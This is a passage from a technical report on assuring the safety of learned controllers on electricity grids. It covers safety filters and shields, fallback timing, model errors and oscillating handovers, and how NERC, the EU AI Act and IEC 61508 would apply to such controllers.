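The filter never acted during the 39-bus generator trip, so the runs with and without it should match, but the published margins correspond to deviations of about 0.25 Hz without the filter and 0.09 Hz with it. The runs may have differed in some other way, so small improvements elsewhere in the table are weak evidence that the filter helps.

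Albustami and colleagues proved safety only for much milder events, in which load rose by 2% and stayed close to its forecast. The proofs covered voltage on the four-generator grid and frequency on the 39-bus grid, where the calculation took about eight minutes. The theory does not cover relays or equipment that reaches its limits. On a 140-bus grid, a preliminary attempt to prepare the equations did not finish in practical time.

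#### A shield for network switching

For discrete actions, such as disconnecting a line, researchers often call the filter a shield. Malik's shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if a line would exceed its limit. The baseline is a standard learned agent with no shield. The table shows how each design performed on the 14-bus grid after a forced line outage.

| Agent | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line loading | Actions blocked per run |
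|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 50 | 121% | None |
| Standard agent with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the standard agent's survival but did not prevent overloads. It checks only whether the next step is within limits, not whether the grid can recover from there. The replacement for a blocked action may also be unsafe. In one of the paper's two descriptions of the shield, the replacement is to do nothing, which can leave a line overloaded.

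The shield blocked only one of the two-level agent's actions in four runs, so the agent probably survived mostly through its own choices. On the 118-bus grid, the standard agent survived without a shield. A simple policy that relied on the shield there had 18.8 actions blocked per run and a slightly higher peak loading, at 91% against 88%. The shield also predicted each action's effects using the simulator's own equations, an advantage that no real control room has.

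### The time budget

A switch works only if detection, switching and the response together take less time than the grid takes to reach its limit. If the fallback's output rises steadily over T seconds until it covers the whole loss, the condition is

detection time + switching time + T/2 ≤ margin to the limit / initial rate of fall

The delay includes both detection and switching. The response time T counts as T/2 because the fallback covers, on average, half of the loss while it builds up. The table applies this calculation to the 1.8 GW loss in the first section, with a limit of 48.8 Hz, and to South Australia, where generators disconnect at 47 Hz.

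| Situation | Initial fall (Hz per second) | Time to the limit with no response (s) | Longest T after a 0.2 s delay (s) | Longest T after a 1 s delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 GW·s stored | 0.225 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| 100 GW·s stored | 0.45 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| South Australia, 2016 | About 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Impossible |
| South Australia at half that rate | 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Impossible |

These figures assume that the failed controller does nothing. If it charges batteries at 0.5 GW during the one-second delay, the longest T with 100 GW·s drops from 3.3 to 2.2 seconds, because frequency falls faster and the batteries have to stop charging before they can discharge.

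A filter needs no separate detection step because it checks every action, but its calculations take time. Albustami and colleagues' filter had a limit of 20 milliseconds per step. It averaged at most 15 milliseconds but took up to 87 during the most severe voltage test. In the frequency tests it always took less than two milliseconds, which is fast enough even for South Australia.

South Australia was consuming 1,826 MW when the storm struck, according to AEMO's official report on the blackout, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017). A fallback would have had to replace about half of that in about half a second. AEMO concluded that collapse was inevitable once the state had separated from the rest of the grid.

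Most of AEMO's remedies allow more time to respond. One scheme would disconnect customers as soon as flow on the connection to Victoria jumps, without waiting for frequency to fall. In 2016 the connection tripped about 0.7 seconds after the last wind farm cut its output, so such a scheme would have had up to that long to prevent the separation.

Another remedy limits the flow from Victoria so that losing the connection does not make frequency fall faster than 3 Hz per second. AEMO also introduced a minimum number of synchronous generators. Both rules restrict normal operation so that load shedding has time to work. However, the flow limit covers only the loss of the connection. If wind farms cut their output before the connection is lost, as they did in 2016, frequency could again fall faster than 3 Hz per second.

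### When the filter uses the wrong model

In the frequency example, the filter needs an accurate estimate of how much generation the grid has lost. Suppose the operator knows that a 1.8 GW power station has tripped but not that 0.7 GW of small generators tripped with it. The frequency then settles at 48.85 Hz instead of 49.2 Hz, barely above the level at which Britain starts to disconnect customers. If the learned controller relies on the same estimate, the filter will not correct the error.

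Albustami and colleagues avoided this problem in their generator trip tests by giving the filter a new model of the grid at the instant of the trip. On a real grid, a person or an automatic system would first have to detect which generator had tripped.

A filter can also have the wrong limit. In Spain, a filter with a 435 kV limit would have calculated a comfortable margin of 17 kV on the 400 kV network when the first plants tripped.

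One alternative is to measure the effect of a disturbance instead of predicting it. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) presents a filter that uses only the frequency at each inverter and how fast that frequency is changing. If frequency is falling faster than the barrier condition allows, the inverter keeps adding power until the fall is slow enough. It withdraws the extra power once the condition no longer requires it. In the example above, the filter would respond to the full 2.5 GW loss without being given its size, if the inverters had enough power.

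This moves the difficulty from the model to the measurement. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating the rate of change directly from measured frequency can amplify noise. For example, two readings taken 20 milliseconds apart, each wrong by up to 0.002 Hz, can give a rate that is wrong by 0.2 Hz per second, half of the fastest fall allowed at 50 Hz in the table above. Taking the readings 200 milliseconds apart cuts the error to 0.02 Hz per second, but the estimate lags by about a tenth of a second.

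False frequency readings during a short circuit, as in the Blue Cut fire, could make many inverters add power that the grid does not need. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese bound how far measurement errors and delays can push frequency past its limit, but their bounds rely on a simplified model with grid-following inverters. According to *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems*, extending the design to transmission grids with grid-forming inverters and dynamic loads is still an open problem.

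### When load shedding raises the voltage

In the Iberian blackout, load shedding worked as designed and made the overvoltage worse. When frequency is falling and voltage is rising, shedding load helps stop the fall in frequency but raises the voltage further, so shedding it faster would not resolve the conflict. To stop the voltage rising, the grid needs more load or more equipment that absorbs reactive power.

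A filter with both limits faces the same problem. If the frequency limit requires at least 800 MW of load shedding but the voltage limit allows no more than 500 MW, no amount satisfies both. An optimisation like Albustami and colleagues' would still return an answer by accepting some violation of each limit, but the answer would depend on how heavily engineers had weighted a hertz of frequency violation against a kilovolt of voltage violation. They would have to choose those weights by studying which violation leads to more relay trips.

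Designers can reply that the fallback needs more than one kind of action. A scheme could connect reactors before shedding load, or shed load where it raises voltage least. AEMO likewise found that South Australia could survive alone only with enough inertia for load shedding to work, enough frequency control afterwards, and a strong enough grid to control high voltages.

This reply is sound, but acting on it makes the fallback more complicated. A relay that sheds load at 48.8 Hz needs one measurement, while a scheme that coordinates reactors and load shedding needs voltage readings from many places, remote switches and a model of how each action affects voltage. A fallback that complicated needs its own assurance argument.

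### Switching back and forth

A system near the boundary of the recoverable set may switch repeatedly between the learned controller and the backup, and each switch can disturb the grid. If 100 batteries switch together, and the two controllers differ by 5 MW at each battery, the grid gains or loses 500 MW with each switch. With 100 GW·s of stored kinetic energy, that changes the rate of frequency change by 0.125 Hz per second.

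Damare and colleagues reduce this risk with a separate rule for returning control. The learned controller resumes only when

h ≥ m × η × |dh/dt|

which means that h would stay positive for at least m more control periods at its current rate of change. The system also has to be far enough from its other limits. With m = 2, the backup stayed in charge for an average of seven or eight periods, and with m = 4 for 16 to 19 periods, or at most about 61 milliseconds.

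A longer wait also helped the researchers retrain the neural network, which they did while the backup was in charge. With m = 2, the retrained networks still failed on some of the misleading inputs, but with m = 3 or 4 they handled all of them.

Even 61 milliseconds is very short compared with a frequency disturbance that lasts many seconds. On a large grid, engineers could keep the batteries on the backup until the disturbance ends, then return them to learned control in small groups. This reduces performance somewhat but does not reduce safety, as long as the backup is sound. A filter largely avoids the problem because it makes gradual corrections. Albustami and colleagues prove that, within the range where their model is valid, a small change in the grid's state causes only a proportionately small change in their filter's output.

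### A backup for a grid that no longer exists

The recoverable set depends on the grid's stored energy. In the earlier example, with 200 GW·s stored, the switch to a backup that takes two seconds to respond can wait until frequency falls to 49.03 Hz. If stored energy has since halved and nobody has changed the setting, the decision rule will work as designed but switch too late, and frequency will fall to about 48.58 Hz, well below the limit.

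The backup can also become unstable, even if it uses ordinary droop control, as the battery fleet with a half-second delay did when stored energy halved. A learned controller retrained for the new conditions might then be safer than its backup. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese's local filter has a similar weakness, because their error bounds hold only if its gain stays below a limit that halves when inertia halves.

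Damare and colleagues calculated a separate function h for each of three combinations of equipment in their microgrid. Doing this for every layout of a national grid would be impractical. They plan to extend the method to uncertain dynamics and to learn the unknown parts of a system's behaviour from data, but the proof would then depend on what the model had learned.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the backup with checks while the system runs, so the backup can be an unverified neural network or optimiser. They prove that the architecture is safe and demonstrate it on groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft. On a power grid, such checks could use the latest estimate of inertia and the current network layout. But they would also rely on predictions of the grid's behaviour,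 so they would still miss a relay whose setting nobody had recorded.

Regular tests can catch some of these problems, because an operator can schedule a handover to the backup but not a severe disturbance. Monthly tests at 100 battery sites would give 300 results in three months. By the rule of three, 300 successes would put the failure rate below about 1% if the sites fail independently. The tests would show that the switch works and that the backup is stable in ordinary conditions, but not how 100 backups behave together during a fault.

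### Operators out of practice

Automation can leave operators less able to take over from it. Suppose that a control room has six teams and two severe disturbances a year, so each team handles one about every three years. If a learned controller handles nine out of ten without help, each team handles one about every 30 years. The disturbances left to the teams would also tend to be the hardest, since the controller could not handle them.

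Human operators cannot act quickly enough to serve as the fallback in the first seconds of a frequency disturbance, however well they are trained. They are more useful when a grid deteriorates over minutes or needs to be restored after a collapse. In South Australia, the grid collapsed at 16:18 and the operators began their restart plan at 16:30. The first customers had power again by 19:00, and by midnight 80% to 90% of the load that could be restored was back.

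Some of the equipment for this rarely used procedure failed. The order in which staff switched equipment prevented the restart service at Quarantine Power Station from working, and an emergency diesel generator at Mintaro tripped soon after starting. AEMO found that the Mintaro failure did not delay the restoration. It also found that operators lacked detailed procedures for running the grid during a long suspension of the electricity market.

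Operators can use simulators to practise handling more severe events than they would ever meet at work. They can also make some routine decisions themselves, with the learned controller only advising. Both help, but a training simulator has the same gaps as the one that trained the controller. Drills are therefore most useful if they include failures of the fallback, such as a battery fleet that does not respond or a power station that does not restart.

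## What standards, regulators and laws require

Before a learned controller may act on a transmission grid, its developer has to convince others that it is safe. In North America, the owner of an automatic scheme that protects the wider grid needs approval from a reliability coordinator, which oversees grid security across a large area. In the European Union, developers of some grid AI will have to meet legal requirements from December 2027, mostly through self-assessment. A controller inside an inverter mainly has to pass the tests for connecting its plant to the grid.

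### Assurance cases, certification and compliance

An assurance case is a document that sets out the assurance argument for one system in one setting, so that a reviewer can challenge any part of it. Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product or process meets a published standard. Compliance means meeting a rule, whether or not the rule makes the grid safe.

Plants that complied with Spain's fixed power factor rule still helped to raise voltage in April 2025. An assurance case would have had to go beyond compliance and defend the claim that the rule kept voltage under control.

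When Ofgem reviewed Britain's lower inertia floor, it asked for better evidence that the model was right, much as a reviewer of an assurance case would. A learned controller would face the same request.

### The review of remedial action schemes

The nearest precedent is the approval of remedial action schemes, which detect specified conditions on the grid and act automatically. For example, a scheme might reduce a power station's output when one of its two lines trips. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) is the mandatory North American standard for them, which the federal energy regulator approved in FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). The process works as follows:

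1. The owner submits the design, including the conditions the scheme is for, its actions, its detection logic and settings, and the supporting studies.
2. The reliability coordinator reviews it, normally within four months.
3. The owner resolves every problem that the review finds before the scheme enters service.
4. Grid planners re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years, and the owner tests it at least every six, or every twelve if a failure could not cause a collapse.
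5. Whenever the scheme acts, or fails to act when it should, the owner has 120 days to help analyse what happened.

The table lists the main demands and how a learned controller might meet them.

| Demand | Could a learned controller meet it? |
|---|---|
| Studies show that the actions work in the listed conditions | Yes, in simulation |
| The logic links conditions to the right actions | Easily for a single response curve, but hardly for a network that sets load shedding at 34 buses |
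| A mistaken action caused by one faulty component leaves the grid stable and within its limits | Yes, if the controller's authority is small enough |
| The scheme still does its job if one component fails | Only if the backup does not depend on the same network |
| A change in logic gets a new review | Yes, but this could delay every retraining by months |

The third demand is the most promising because engineers can meet it without understanding the neural network. They can treat the whole network as the faulty component and simulate the worst commands it could give. If it controls 300 MW of batteries, the largest sudden error is a 600 MW switch from full charging to full discharging. On a 50 Hz grid with 102 GW·s of stored energy, this would initially change frequency by about 0.15 Hz per second, a third of the rate for a 1.8 GW loss. Engineers would also need to simulate commands that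 alternate in time with a weakly damped oscillation, which could do more harm than one large step. However, a controller limited to 300 MW of batteries can't contribute much in a severe disturbance.

Under the standard, changing the logic requires a new review unless the change only corrects an error, but changing a setting, such as lowering a trigger level from 500 to 450 MW, does not. Retraining a neural network could count as either, because it changes only the network's coefficients, but those coefficients determine its logic. It is safer to treat retraining as a change of logic, since a retrained network may respond differently to every disturbance.

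The analysis after an event must also establish whether the scheme "responded as designed". Engineers can check this for a relay by comparing its action with its written settings. A similar check on a neural network means little unless the developer has specified in advance what the network should do, beyond the reward it was trained to maximise.

The standard covers only some controllers. NERC gives centrally controlled undervoltage load shedding as an example of a remedial action scheme, so a learned version would need this review. But NERC's definition excludes ordinary generator controls, such as governors and voltage regulators. It would probably also exclude a learned frequency controller inside a battery plant, even though that controller acts faster than ordinary generator controls.

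### Advice on autonomy

In its April 2024 *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* to the US Department of Energy, NERC was fairly open to using AI in grid control. It listed possible uses including voltage control, stability control, load-frequency control and protection settings that adapt without human intervention. This is weak support for autonomy, because NERC called its view preliminary and based the list partly on a 2016 slide presentation and AI-generated information. It also set no conditions for giving an AI system authority to act.

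*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) takes a stricter position. It rules out autonomous control by generative AI, which produces text or images, in systems where a failure would have severe consequences. A person may use the AI's suggestions but must make the final decision. The briefing comes from a group of control-system suppliers convened by the International Society of Automation (ISA), but it is not an official ISA position. Participants came from companies such as ABB, Hitachi and Schneider Electric, and one came from NERC.

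The suppliers draw their "bright line" between deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones. They put machine learning mostly on the acceptable, deterministic side. This criterion does not address rare events, because a trained neural network with fixed coefficients is deterministic but can still respond wrongly to an unfamiliar disturbance, and it would repeat the mistake whenever it received the same input. Determinism helps engineers reproduce and investigate a failure, but it does not make a controller safe.

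The briefing's account of nuclear power stations is a better guide. When operators began replacing analogue circuits with digital ones in the 1990s, the software was too large to prove correct mathematically. For some extremely high-impact systems, engineers enclosed the digital device within a simple logic device that they could test completely. A safety filter around a learned controller uses the same idea, but a grid filter also needs a model of how the grid will respond.

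CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, has concentrated on decision support. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* summarises work that a group of CIGRE members finished in mid-2024. The group surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, and examined five uses, none of which is fast automatic control: renewable forecasting, assessment of grid stability, alarm management, visual inspection and congestion management. According to the summary, reducing human oversight can leave people with less understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect operations.

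*CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, by Wills, summarises four principles from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The principles say that owners should understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, establish governance and assurance, and build safety and security into the systems that use it. The agency's guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how much evidence would justify letting a controller act alone on a transmission grid.

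### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to developers of AI systems, which it calls providers, and to the organisations that use those systems. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An explanatory passage adds that safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function.

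A learned load-shedding scheme fits this description well because it protects the grid in emergencies and the grid runs without it on ordinary days. Everyday frequency control is harder to classify. A grid cannot function without it, which suggests it falls outside the explanatory passage, but its failure could endanger people, which brings it within the definition. If the passage took precedence over the definition, the high-risk rules would not cover some of the most essential controllers. The law firm Cooley notes that the 2026 amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also clarifies its scope, so developers need to check the amended wording.

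For a high-risk system, the provider has to:

- manage risks throughout the system's life, and test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance;
- document its design, training data, test results and known limitations;
- use data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose;
- make the system record events automatically;
- design it so that people can oversee it and stop it;
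- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The documentation could supply much of an assurance case, but two of these duties, representative data and oversight, are difficult to apply to rare disturbances. To make the data representative, the provider would have to add simulated disturbances and justify relying on the simulator. Oversight of a controller that acts in milliseconds has to rely on limits set beforehand and an automatic fallback.

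For electricity supply, the Act generally lets providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They must repeat it after a substantial modification. If a system continues to learn in service, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A developer could therefore get approval for a range of retraining in advance, which the North American review of remedial action schemes does not offer. To justify this, the developer would need evidence that every network within the range is safe, such as a stability proof that holds for all allowed coefficients.

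These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes electricity supply. For high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to a statement by the EU's member governments in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal duties into working procedures, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

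### Functional safety standards and neural networks

Functional safety concerns equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as a system that shuts down a chemical reactor. The main general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by integrity level. For a function that acts only occasionally, the highest permitted probability of failure each time it is needed is:

| Integrity level | Highest probability of failure |
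|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 |

At two qualifying disturbances a year, it would take about 150 years without a failure to show from operating records alone that a controller meets level 2. The standard therefore relies mainly on how engineers design the equipment. It separates random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay, from systematic failures, which come from errors in design or software. Engineers calculate the probability of random failures, and guard against systematic ones by writing precise requirements, tracing each one to the code that implements it, and reviewing and testing the result.

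A neural network fits this scheme badly. Its output can be dangerous even when its hardware works and its code runs correctly. The error is systematic, but it lies in thousands of coefficients set by training rather than in the code, and engineers cannot trace a requirement such as "do not raise voltage during an oscillation" to any particular coefficient.

Redundancy helps less too. Suppose that two channels each fail in a share p of the events in which they are needed, and that a share β of those failures affects both channels at once. If their other failures are independent, both channels fail in about

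β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

of events. With p = 1% and β = 5%, a plausible figure for hardware, this is 0.06%, about 17 times better than a single channel. But two channels that run the same neural network on the same readings share every wrong decision. For those errors β is 1, and the second channel adds nothing.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. That entry covers only fault correction and is not a general ban on learned control. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, the second needs additional measures, and no known measures are sufficient for the third. An increasing response curve with one input might qualify for the first class, because an engineer can plot and check all of it. A neural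 network that controls load shedding at dozens of buses would be much harder to place there.

The report also describes supervising an AI component with a function that keeps the system within safe limits. A developer could then apply IEC 61508 to a conventional safety filter and leave the neural network outside the safety function. This would make certification easier, but certifying the filter's hardware and software would not show that its grid model is correct.

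### New York's audit

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission began an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities must report twice a year, with the first filings due within 60 days. They must describe how they use AI and whether each model is classical machine learning or generative AI (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*).

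The audit is an inventory and does not approve or reject any system. Regulators mentioned uses such as inspections, outage management and customer service, but not control of the transmission grid. For grid safety, the distinction between classical and generative models matters less than whether a system can act without human approval. A classical neural network that switches equipment can do more damage than a chatbot that drafts letters. Utilities could state whether a system can act without approval when they describe each use, but a direct question would make the answers easier to compare.

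### Do the rules block useful controllers or miss risky ones?

*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which draws on a survey of 110 experts, concludes that grid operators need to change how they develop software so that AI tools can progress faster without reducing safety or the quality of testing. Antoine Marot of the French grid operator RTE co-wrote the paper and also led the CIGRE group, whose survey was almost the same size, so the two surveys may not be independent evidence.

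Months of review for each retraining would be a burden for a controller that has to keep up with a changing grid. But the suppliers' briefing reports that companies hesitate to invest because regulators have given so little guidance. A clear standard for learned controllers might therefore speed up their adoption, even if it were demanding.

Some worry that grid codes miss the software inside inverters. The codes set most of their requirements for a plant at or near its connection point, such as how it must respond to a given fall in frequency. A manufacturer can therefore replace a droop controller with a neural network as long as the plant still meets these requirements. Supporters of such rules can argue that only a plant's behavior affects the grid, however its controller works. The rules also leave room for better designs and protect manufacturers' trade secrets.

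This defence works well for simple controllers. If a droop controller responds correctly to frequency falls of 0.1 and 0.3 Hz, engineers can be fairly confident about 0.2 Hz. They have less reason to assume that a neural network with many inputs behaves well between or beyond the tested points. Even conventional software has caused problems in untested conditions, as the limit on voltage dips in South Australia's wind turbines did.

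Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* argues that a vendor's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the record of software and settings that utilities keep under a NERC security standard. Ampyx Cyber sells advice on such standards, so it has an interest in pointing out gaps, but the concern is reasonable. A process that tracks version numbers and security patches may miss a new file of coefficients.

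Responsibility is also divided. According to the suppliers' briefing, sector regulators' rules typically bind the owners of equipment, not its manufacturers. The EU AI Act does bind developers, but only if the controller falls within its scope. NERC is drafting a voluntary guideline on commissioning plants with inverters, addressed to manufacturers as well as owners and planners. A 2026 presentation by Texas RE, the regional body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, lists model validation after commissioning, periodic tests and the failure modes of complex plant controls among its topics. NERC is also preparing mandatory rules for AI, but these treat AI as a load. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that they would cover computational loads of 50 MW or more.

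A modest change to the grid codes would close much of the gap. The codes would require manufacturers to disclose whether a control rule is learned, which measurements it uses and the most power it can command, and would require plants to repeat their tests after any change to its coefficients. Manufacturers would not have to publish the coefficients. Operators could then add up the megawatts that depend on the same neural network, a total they need before they can simulate all its copies failing together.
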